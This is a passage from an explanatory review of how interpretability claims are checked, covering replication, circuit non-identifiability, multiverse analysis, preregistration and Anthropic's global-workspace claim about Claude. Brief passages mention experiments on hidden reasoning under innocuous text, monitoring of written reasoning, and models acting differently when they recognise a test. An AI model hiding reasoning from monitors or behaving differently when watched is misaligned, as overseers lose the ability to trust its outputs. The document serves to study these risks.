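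The auditors reject the central claim and ask for a new, preregistered study with a better metric. On the proposed platform, their finding could support a guideline about metrics. The platform would also link each claim to the claims it depends on. "These components do the reasoning" depends on "the score reflects the model's decision", and a plan to retrain only those components depends on both. Once the auditors had marked the assumption about the score as false, the platform would warn the developers, even if they had never heard of the audit.

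An invented study with one clear fault can show how an audit would work, but not how often auditors would find the faults in real studies. These auditors also knew which mistake to look for. Other researchers had already learned that the choice of metric matters in activation patching, and the guidelines are meant to pass on that kind of knowledge.

### Precedents, and a platform without users

Lan and colleagues point to three fields that have agreed on standards. In biology, MIAME sets out the minimum that researchers must report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and repeat it. Microarray experiments measure the activity of many genes at once. In medicine, GRADE is a framework for rating the certainty of the evidence behind a recommendation. In software, High Integrity C++ is a set of programming rules for the code in cars, aircraft and embedded systems.

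GRADE is the closest precedent for scoring claims, while MIAME is closer to a rule about sharing seeds and code. A biologist can follow MIAME fully and still draw the wrong conclusion. The precedents show that researchers and practitioners can agree on rules, but Lan and colleagues give no figures on how much the rules improved the work. Interpretability researchers also have less to build on, because they haven't agreed on what counts as a good experiment.

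The platform depends on active users but has none yet, as the paper's limitations section acknowledges. The authors hope to test the idea, possibly with surveys and workshops. They take the discussions on LessWrong as evidence that researchers will do this work without formal rewards. But commenters there already have an audience, which a new site would lack at first.

### Who gets credit for checking

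Schaeffer and colleagues want the conferences that already make careers in machine learning to reward checking too, through a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the largest three, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Journals have standard ways to publish comments and corrections, but the big conferences generally don't, and they can't force authors to withdraw a flawed paper after acceptance. Critics are left with blogs and social media, where Schaeffer and colleagues think a debate can depend on who has more followers. Researchers whose flawed paper is criticized in a blog post can also dismiss the post until people lose interest, because only the paper passed peer review.

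Reviewers for the track would ask whether a critique is rigorous and constructive, whether it concerns a central claim, and how much it changes what the field believes. Complaints only about missing credit would not qualify. The criticized authors would have a say in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper.

Schaeffer and colleagues avoided the word "reproducibility" in the track's name because a result can be reproducible even when its interpretation is wrong. In one example close to interpretability, several prominent papers had claimed that networks trained to keep track of their own position naturally develop representations like those in mammalian brains. Schaeffer and others showed that the researchers had built these representations in through subtle design choices. Several of the paper's examples are refutations by its own authors, who would benefit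 from such a track, though this doesn't make the examples wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues also admit that refutations can fail, and mention one whose authors had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments.

They argue that criticism gets too little attention, noting that Nakkiran's comment in Distill on adversarial examples has 2 percent as many citations as the paper it discusses. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because readers could also learn of Nakkiran's argument from the original authors' reply and not cite him.

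NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track, but no major conference is known to have created a track of that name. The closest is a NeurIPS track for reproducibility studies. In *MLRC 2026*, the organizers announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, would become an official NeurIPS track in 2026. They acknowledged that such studies do badly in a field that prizes novelty, and invited failed reproductions as well as successful ones.

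The change is modest, and NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. TMLR must accept a study before its authors can present it at NeurIPS, and the study belongs to TMLR's proceedings. Reproducibility has to be the central focus, so a critique of how results are explained, rather than of the results themselves, would not fit easily. Submissions may concern papers from top conferences and journals since 2025, which seems to exclude checks of work that has appeared only as a web article or forum post, as many interpretability claims have. The presentations are in December 2026, so it is too early to know whether the track changes incentives.

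ICLR has a track for blog posts, a less formal kind of writing, and justifies it in the 2026 call by citing "a reproducibility crisis and a reviewing crisis" in machine learning.

Other people have started checking papers without waiting for conferences. Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety and interpretability work, ran a fellowship in the summer of 2026. In *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, the group reports that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for GPT-5.5, a more capable model than those in the original study. The group also wants to keep repeating Ryan Greenblatt's filler-token experiments, which roughly measure how much hidden reasoning a model can do while producing innocuous text. Both sets of experiments are useful for AI safety, but neither tests what a network's internal parts represent.

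The fellows found that published code was sometimes incomplete, used different settings from the paper or wasn't public at all. Writing up a replication could take longer than the engineering, but adding a new model took little effort once they had working code. The group puts the cost at up to $5,000 per paper in most cases. It planned an autumn pilot with one part-time undergraduate, partly because experienced researchers have little incentive to do work that is unlikely to become a full publication. One reader pointed out that newer models may have seen the original paper in training, a problem that good code can't solve. In one well-known experiment, this exposure makes models respond with suspicion to the test scenario, so a different result could mean that the model recognized the experiment.

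zroe1 estimated that a junior researcher can check a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that about $200,000 a year would pay for a small team to cover most of the important safety papers. One reader said they would probably give at least $100,000 to an organization that did this work well. Money may therefore be less of an obstacle than finding people who will make a career of checking papers.

### Too early, too reassuring or unnecessary

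Some researchers think the field is too young for standards. A fixed rule written in February 2024, for example, could have locked in Anthropic's short-lived advice to use ghost grads. Lan and colleagues reply that their guidelines would be revisable, and that general techniques such as activation patching and steering will outlast particular recipes. The ghost-grads case partly supports them, because the platform could have alerted people who had adopted the method.

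Even a good rule can miss some effects. The logit difference revealed the fault in the heart attack study, but it compares only two answers, so it would not detect a component that raises both equally. Lan and colleagues' general procedure therefore includes repeating the analysis with other metrics.

False assurance is harder to guard against. Lan and colleagues built a small tool that uses a language model to check a written explanation of a circuit against ten criteria. On a toy explanation of the circuit that picks out "Mary", it ticked every criterion except testing with several random seeds and checking what happens when two components are equally good candidates for removal. The tool looks for evidence in the text and runs no experiments, so a persuasive explanation of the wrong circuit could get the same marks.

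A much larger project shows how a completed form can conceal the lack of a real check. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face and the research site AlphaXiv invited people to use coding agents to reproduce papers from that year's ICML. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* required a logbook with a page for each claim, and Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* says an automated judge checked the published logbooks. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks in 19 days. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23 percent. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results.

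This is an impressive amount of public checking, but the logbooks vary in what they test. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, took on a benchmark for recommending AI agents to users. In the experiment, a language model solved four of five mathematics problems. This result has no bearing on recommending agents, yet the logbook has an official-looking table of claims and verdicts. JIghomena labeled the tests as toy-scale and counted none of the five claims as verified, but still expected a point for each.

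Lan and colleagues warn against treating a passed checklist as proof of quality, and they want auditors to weigh it with other evidence. Researchers can do that, but a hospital or regulator is less able to and may see only that the study passed. The neurons in Yavuz's study passed the usual causal checks even though their description was wrong, so a certificate based on those checks could have misled the hospitals and regulators it was meant for.

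A more practical objection is that if a method works, for example if steering improves a model's behaviour, a developer may not need a certified explanation. Lan and colleagues answer that somebody still has to define "works", and that success on one benchmark may not carry over to the situations in which people use the model. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a LessWrong review of a proposal to judge interpretability by such practical tasks, broadly supports the approach but finds a similar gap. It cites a case in which researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model's score for misaligned behaviour rose from 0 percent to 8 percent. The reviewer finds the second figure more believable but asks how anyone would notice if the task had stopped tracking real safety. The score alone doesn't show whether the intervention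 removed the model's suspicion or disturbed the model enough to cause some of the bad behaviour.

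## The view that neither comments nor repeat runs can validate an explanation without controls

Some researchers think comments and repeat runs are usually weak checks of an explanation, whoever carries them out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. If another lab had repeated the study with another salmon, it might have found such regions too. According to the paper, interpretability has a similar problem, because probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

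The argument has four steps:

1. Several different explanations can fit the same measurements.
2. To get from measurements to an explanation, researchers have to choose a metric, a type of ablation, a threshold and so on, and more than one option is usually defensible.
3. People in the same field often choose the same options, so a result can recur, and readers can agree about it, because they share a method.
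4. A successful check therefore supports an explanation only to the extent that the check would probably have failed if the explanation were wrong.

A control is anything that gives a check a real chance to fail. It could be a null baseline, such as a random network or a random set of components, or a test of a rival explanation, such as Gabriel Goh's leakage test in the Distill discussion.

### How much a successful replication is worth

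Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be. Let $H$ mean that the explanation is right and $E$ that a replication succeeds. Then

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}.$$

Suppose a reader thinks the explanation is as likely to be right as wrong, and that the replication would succeed 90 percent of the time if it is right. If the replication would also succeed 80 percent of the time when the explanation is wrong, then a success raises the reader's belief from 50 percent to

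$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 53 \text{ percent}.$$

A reader might give an explanation a 50 percent chance of being right and expect a replication to succeed 90 percent of the time if it is. If the replication would also succeed 80 percent of the time when the explanation is wrong, a success raises the reader's belief only to 53 percent, and a failure lowers it to 33 percent. If it would succeed only 10 percent of the time when the explanation is wrong, a success raises belief to 90 percent, and a failure lowers it to 10 percent. The value of a replication therefore depends on how easily the result arises when the explanation is wrong.

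Running many weak replications is a slow way to make up for this. Matching one strong success would take 19 independent weak ones, and real replications are seldom independent. If the first succeeded because of a flaw in the method, the next one with the same method will probably succeed for the same reason and add almost no evidence.

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real claim, and "wrong" covers many alternatives, including some nobody has thought of. But a baseline can give a rough idea of how easily a result arises. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) extracted a circuit repeatedly from the same trained model and compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items in both sets by the number in either and ranges from 0 for sets with nothing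 in common to 1 for identical sets. The overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, but in a model with three quarters of its weights set to zero, random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. The overlap alone is therefore weak evidence of a successful repeat, though the repeat did provide some evidence, because the rankings of the groups agreed better than chance.

### Many explanations of one small network

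An explanation is non-identifiable if even unlimited data could not distinguish it from its rivals under the field's own criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". A mechanistic explanation should identify which combination the network uses and where in the network it occurs.

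The team tested every possible circuit in this network and found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, they could interpret the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

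Anyone who published just one of these explanations could have reported a perfect score on a causal test, and a careful replicator would have confirmed that score. Choosing the simplest explanation wouldn't have helped much either, because sparsity did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments.

Critics could object that results from a tiny network with spare capacity and a trivial task reveal little about language models. Further experiments by Méloux and colleagues give mixed evidence. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number fell, at least up to four gates, so a large model that needs its capacity for many tasks might allow fewer explanations. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network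 that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. That network is still far from a language model, for which nobody can count the alternatives. The team replies that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

### The choices behind a circuit

To find a circuit in a language model, researchers usually rely on algorithms that score the connections between components and keep the important ones. They judge the circuit by its faithfulness, or how well it reproduces the model's behaviour when they ablate everything else. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) gave an early warning that faithfulness scores depend heavily on the ablation method. They listed six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace the original activation with, and which token positions to ablate.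 No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

Miller and his colleagues retested the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes the sentence about Mary and John. Its discoverers had reported that the circuit recovers 87 percent of the full model's logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. Other reasonable ablations gave scores above 100 percent or below zero, where the wrong name gets the higher logit. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave much higher scores than averaging the logit differences first.

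Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that programmers compile from a known program instead of training, so the correct circuit should be known too. In one, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection counts as outside the circuit if researchers replace its activation with one from another input, which changes nothing, but as part of the circuit if they set the activation to zero, which destroys the positions. They conclude that there is no correct circuit until the researcher decides whether working out the positions is part of the task. Once they had matched the ablations, all three discovery algorithms they tried recovered the expected circuit perfectly. Some disagreements between circuits therefore come from unstated differences in the question, and clearer reporting can resolve them.

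Results can also disagree when the question stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and ran the whole circuit discovery procedure on each sample. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56. It rose to about 0.8 when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts.

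Changing the settings could make the circuits differ even more. In one task, a small Llama model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt. Two combinations of settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared connections. Yet the two circuits matched the full model almost equally well, with outputs that differed from the model's on 19 and 20 percent of inputs. A reader who saw only one circuit would have no reason to suspect that such a different one performed about as well.

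The three authors do not present this instability as proof of non-identifiability. Some of it may be noise that more data or better algorithms would remove. As a tentative minimum, they suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap stays above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets.

Sheng and Fu trained models to write steps of simple proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and tested whether a dense model and one with most of its weights set to zero used the same attention heads. They compared the ten heads with the most connections in each circuit and got an overlap of 0.67. But many heads had equal scores, and the code broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. Rerunning the original code would have reproduced the 0.67, and a commenter could have spotted the problem only by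 knowing how the code broke ties. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the tie-breaking rule along with the extraction method, the threshold and a random baseline.

### Running every defensible analysis

Psychologists had a similar problem. In 2011, Simmons and colleagues warned that undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analyzing data lets researchers present almost anything as significant. Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis in 2016 to make this flexibility visible. A researcher lists the defensible options for each choice an analysis requires, runs every combination and reports how often the conclusion holds. Three choices with four options each make 64 analyses. A conclusion that holds in 60 of them is much safer than one that holds in five, even if the five include the analysis that seemed most natural.

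*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied this method to the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. It varied the discovery algorithm, the type of ablation, the altered prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. The grid had 18,480 combinations, but one discovery algorithm crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit.

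A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. It stated whether the circuit lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale measured disagreement by the flip rate, the probability that two analyses picked at random give different statements:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)},$$

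where $n_c$ is the number of analyses that give statement $c$ and $N$ is the total. The flip rate was 73 percent. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41 percent of the analyses, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28 percent. Mahale's loosest standard for filing a statement was 80 percent agreement.

Circuit size explains much of this disagreement. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 of the network's 32,491 connections. Those with 5,000 or more all gave the early-layer statement and account for most of its cases. About a third had only 10 connections, and circuits that small got about half of the examples right. Neither the largest nor the smallest circuits explain much. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27 percent. Random circuits flipped 38 percent of the time under the same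 conditions, so the discovery algorithms do find something, but more than a quarter of the pairs they produced still placed the behaviour in different parts of the model.

Work by Miller and his co-authors suggests a deeper objection, that it is misleading to count different results as a disagreement if different ablations measure different things. Mahale's data only partly address this. The flip rate was still 70 percent when the type of ablation was fixed and 59 percent when the metric, the most influential choice, was fixed, though differences in size contribute to both figures. The study also covers only one model and one task, and Mahale has not yet reported the planned repeat on a second model.

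### Writing the predictions down first

A multiverse analysis still leaves some flexibility, because someone has to choose the options and decide how to summarize the results. Preregistration limits this by having researchers record dated predictions and an analysis plan before they see the results. Mahale preregistered the grid, the thresholds for success and the program that wrote the statements, and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

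Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, preregistered a large set of experiments on Mamba models. These language models carry a compressed record of the text forward instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. A gate controls how strongly each token changes that record. The gates respond unusually strongly to boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker at the start of a text. In Mamba-2, the newer version, a group of many channels, called a head, shares one gate.

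In the larger of the two main Mamba-2 models, Jiang and Zhang used a probe to find heads whose gates respond to the start marker. Ablating these heads raised the model's loss (its prediction error) just after the marker by 1.70 nats more than ablating random heads did. They then chose a second set, the heads with the highest activation. The two sets shared only 13 of their 254 heads, yet ablating the second did at least as much damage, 2.40 nats. The shared heads could not explain all of this, because in every combination of two model sizes and two kinds of prediction, at least one set still had an effect without them. Many researchers would have concluded from the first result alone that they had found the circuit.

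Changing the gate signal used to find the first set of heads moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the output of those heads moved it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The probe had identified important heads, but the gate signal accounted for little of their effect.

One of their written predictions failed. They had expected at least three of four other measures of the phenomenon to pick out units similar to those the probe picked out, with an overlap above 0.4, but the overlap was 0.07 to 0.15. Without the preregistration, they could have presented the four measures as capturing different aspects of the phenomenon, and readers would not have known that they had expected the measures to agree.

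The problem didn't appear in Mamba-1, where each channel has its own gate and the probe's channels did carry the effect. Jiang and Zhang also found no comparable overlapping sets in four Pythia models. They suggest checking similar claims by finding a second set of components with another method, then ablating the components that belong to only one of the sets. This took only two extra runs in their study.

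### Several circuits as partial accounts

People often reply to these findings that several circuits may each be a useful partial account of the same behaviour. Physicists, for example, can describe motion in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms, which refer to different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues give this example themselves and acknowledge that people who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation.

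Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, provide strong evidence for this reply. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and should predict "D". They built the prompts from tokens in four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed condition. They ran one discovery algorithm three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

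The models did not appear to handle rare and common tokens differently, even though circuits from different bands had different connections, which would usually suggest that they do. The connections specific to one band also helped on the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. As a positive control, the team trained small models to follow two different rules, confirmed in six of them that the rules relied on different components, and showed that their procedure detected the difference. The negative result is therefore not simply due to a procedure that can't detect differences, although the tests could have missed very small differences or ones inside a single component.

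Mahale replies that the circuits in the GPT-2 multiverse are not interchangeable. In 60 percent of cases, two circuits were either both right or both wrong about an example, which is hardly more than chance given how often each was right. This rebuttal is weaker than it sounds, because many of the smallest circuits were little better than guessing and the largest were right about 95 percent of the time. Low agreement beyond chance among the largest means only that their few mistakes fell on different examples. Both studies' results can be correct, because Bayat Makou's team changed the input and kept the method, while Mahale changed the method and got circuits of very uneven quality.

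The reply succeeds for claims that certain parts contribute to a behaviour. Sheng and Fu compared circuits for proofs that combine several rules with circuits for the single rules. In the sparse model, they ablated the components found only in the circuits for combined proofs. Accuracy on those proofs fell from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99 percent. This effect is real whether or not other circuits exist. The reply also succeeds for many practical claims, since a set of components can be a good place to intervene without being the only one. It can also succeed for claims about function across models. Trott treats a shared function as the minimum requirement for calling two circuits the same, wherever they are in the network.

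It doesn't justify the claim that a model uses one algorithm rather than another, that a behaviour belongs to the late layers, or that two models work differently because their circuits look different. It also doesn't reconcile explanations that contradict each other. For example, the two-hop and shortcut accounts of the champagne answer predict different results when someone replaces France with Japan inside the model.

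The reply also gives little support to claims that the rest of the network plays no part in a behavior. A developer who disables one circuit to stop a harmful behavior needs to know whether another circuit can still produce it, and the first circuit's faithfulness doesn't show that.

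## A test case from 2026: the claim of a global workspace in Claude

Both before and after publication, outsiders criticized Anthropic's claim that Claude has a kind of global workspace, so the case shows when comments can change a claim. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* came out in July 2026 with three commentaries by invited experts who had seen a draft.

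Global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, holds that the brain has many specialized processors, for vision, movement and so on, which mostly work in parallel and without awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all the processors can use it. A person can then report that information, reason with it and act on it, which philosophers call access consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues claim that Claude has a small set of representations that function as a workspace, and that most of its processing happens outside that set. They take no position on phenomenal consciousness, which concerns whether having the information also feels like something.

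### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Researchers call the list of numbers that passes through a model's layers the residual stream. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a way to estimate from this list, before it reaches the last layer, which tokens the model has become more likely to produce, either next or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

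Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is its final version at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in $h_{\text{final},t'}$ changes when each number in $h_{\ell,t}$ changes slightly. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions and over 1,000 prompts similar to training text.

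The average matters because a concept's effects vary between prompts. In a question about legs, an activation that represents a spider may raise the score of "8". Over many unrelated prompts, such effects should mostly cancel, leaving the model's general tendency to say "spider".

To read an activation $h$ at layer $\ell$, the researcher multiplies it by this table and applies the model's usual last steps:

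$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big),$$

where norm rescales the list, $W_U$ is the matrix that gives each token its score, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and so treats every layer as if it used the same coordinates as the last one. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses agree in the last few layers, while the J-lens gives readable results earlier.

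Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction tied to one token, called a J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of all points that a few of these vectors can form with non-negative weights:

$$\Big\{\sum_i a_i v_i \;:\; a_i \ge 0,\ \text{at most } k \text{ of the } a_i \text{ are nonzero}\Big\},$$

where $v_i$ is the vector for token $i$ and $k$ is usually 25 or less. Despite its name, this isn't a linear subspace. Adding two members of a subspace always gives another member, but adding two points of the J-space can require 50 vectors. With $k = 1$ and three arrows on a sheet of paper, the J-space would be three rays. The arrows point in enough directions to describe the whole sheet, yet most of the sheet lies off the rays. In Claude, too, there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so together they may span the entire residual stream. Only the limit on how many may be active at once makes the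 J-space small.

Most of the experiments swap one concept for another. To replace "spider" with "ant", the researchers put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, compute how much of each the activation contains, $c = V^{+}h$ (where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), exchange the two amounts and write them back:

$$h \leftarrow h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. The rest of the activation stays the same.

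### What Anthropic's experiments found

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer", but after they swapped the J-lens vectors for soccer and rugby, it answered "Rugby". This result is close to guaranteed because they had chosen J-lens vectors for their effect on output. For a more informative test, they computed concept directions without the lens and split each into a J-space part, which carried only 6 to 7 percent of its variance, and a remainder. They then scaled both parts to the same size. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainder.

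They ran a similar test on 90 two-hop questions, like the one about the country that makes champagne. Swapping the J-space part of the bridge entity's direction changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for swapping the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6 percent when they also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, so most of its effect came from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space. This is a good control because the result would have been different if the lens had picked up only a by-product of reasoning that happens elsewhere.

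Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swaps across 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital, language or continent, to test whether many processes can use the same representation. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They suggest that the number swaps may have failed because Claude calculates with small numbers outside the workspace, or because it represents them inside the workspace in a form that the vectors for number tokens don't match.

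Other experiments looked at tasks that don't depend on the J-space. The team showed Claude eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and swapped that language for another in the J-space, for example replacing Spanish with French. Claude then named the wrong language, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a broader test, the team removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. With the widest band, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-hop questions but barely fell on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell less when Claude could write out its steps.

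The same kind of removal, over a narrower band, made Claude's accounts of its own experience more mechanical. But it also made Claude's descriptions of a person opening a letter more mechanical, so the result doesn't show that the J-space gives Claude special access to itself.

Finally, the team looked for the structure that the theory describes. Readable content appears from roughly 38 to 92 percent of the way through the network. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variance in the activations. Within this band, the next processing block amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. A small group of attention heads also copies J-space content from one position to another. When the team switched these heads off, Claude's success rate at reporting a concept planted in its activations fell from 54 to 9 percent.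 Switching off the same number of random heads did not lower it.

### Experiments added before publication

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, discussed the draft with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in late May and early June 2026. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research, but in the first version of their commentary they objected that the paper had not shown what they call ignition. When a faint image crosses the threshold of awareness in a person, brain activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads. Below the threshold, the activity dies away. At the threshold, the same image triggers ignition on some trials and not on others. Dehaene and Naccache suggested giving the model inputs of graded strength and looking for a similar jump.

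Gurnee and colleagues added such an experiment. In sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' input vectors, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$, and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer they measured where the activation lay on the line between pure $B$ and pure $A$. In early layers it moved along the line roughly in step with $\alpha$. From about 38 percent of the way through the network, it stayed near $B$ and then jumped to $A$. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, most prompts ended up clearly at one country or the other.

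The position measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at the depth where the lens starts to give readable results. It is weaker evidence for ignition. The whole activation jumped, not only its J-space part, although the J-space part became sharp somewhat earlier. A network without a workspace might also have to settle on one reading of an ambiguous word before continuing the sentence. The paper says it is unclear whether competition for the J-space resembles ignition in the brain, and the final commentary still has a paragraph headed "Ignition remains to be fully demonstrated".

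The two neuroscientists' other main doubt was about capacity. People can hold perhaps three or four items in working memory, so 25 seemed high, and they suspected that several tokens described the same thing. The team responded by giving the model lists of 80 words and checking at each comma which words were among the lens's top 25. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared across all the workspace layers combined, and one or two at any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few, including animals the model hadn't reached yet. A single colour word displaced most of the animals.

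This confirms the suspicion, since the lens was showing the category "animal" through many animal words. The paper now cautions that the original figure of 25 is a count of active vectors, not necessarily of ideas. But the introduction to the same part of the paper still says that the J-space holds tens of concepts, and Anthropic's blog post says "a few dozen". Someone who read only the blog post would see just the figure that the new experiment undermined.

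Dehaene and Naccache also suggested tests that psychologists use to separate deliberate control from habit. In Anthropic's version, a passage mentions croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and Claude must name either the country it implies or a different one. Removing the vector for France from the early workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid France. Of all the additions, this one supports the theory best, because general damage to the concept of France would have hurt naming too.

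Another proposal led to a test in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. Early results suggest that Claude needs the J-space when other words separate the two, but not when they are adjacent.

### Doubts about modules and broadcasting

The second commentary comes from Patrick Butlin, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status, and Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities. They distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some of Claude's representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it affects the rest of the model. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace of the kind global workspace theory describes.

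They think the paper provides strong evidence for the weakest claim but only suggestive evidence for a unified stream. For instance, some representations might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little connection between them. The J-lens would find both kinds as long as both made certain words more likely.

The traditional theory also requires the workspace to connect modules, specialized systems that do sophisticated work on their own. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of clearly separate modules in Claude. In the theory, global broadcasting means sending the same information to every module, so it is hard to say what it would mean without modules. The experiments show that J-space content influences many later computations, which is a weaker property than global broadcasting.

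Even that influence may partly reflect how the team selected the vectors. The J-lens picks directions by their effect on the model's output, so later parts of the network can be expected to respond to them strongly. Gurnee and colleagues compared how attention heads handle J-lens vectors with how they handle randomly rotated copies. The rotation keeps the angles between the vectors but destroys their relation to the model's weights. This comparison shows that the directions are special but doesn't explain why. A more demanding control would use directions that aren't tied to words but affect the output just as much. The commentators also point out that the results for attention heads are averages, so a head could score well by copying only fragments of the J-space.

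They accept the name "global workspace" but want readers to know how it differs from the traditional one. The published paper includes similar caveats, but the commentary quotes some of them, so those were already in the version the commentators read and can't be counted as changes made in response. The commentators find the evidence relevant to phenomenal consciousness but remain highly uncertain. Global workspace theory describes what separates conscious from unconscious states in people, and it may leave out conditions that all people meet and Claude doesn't, such as having a living body.

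### Nanda's four claims

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. He separates the paper into four claims and reaches a different verdict on each.

The scientific claim is that models have a "cognitive space", a kind of working memory for the intermediate steps of a computation. He is persuaded of this, though he already suspected something like it existed and doesn't accept every detail about its structure. He also accepts the methodological claim that both lenses can find this space and that the J-lens does it better. Most of its measured advantage comes from including effects on later tokens as well as the next one.

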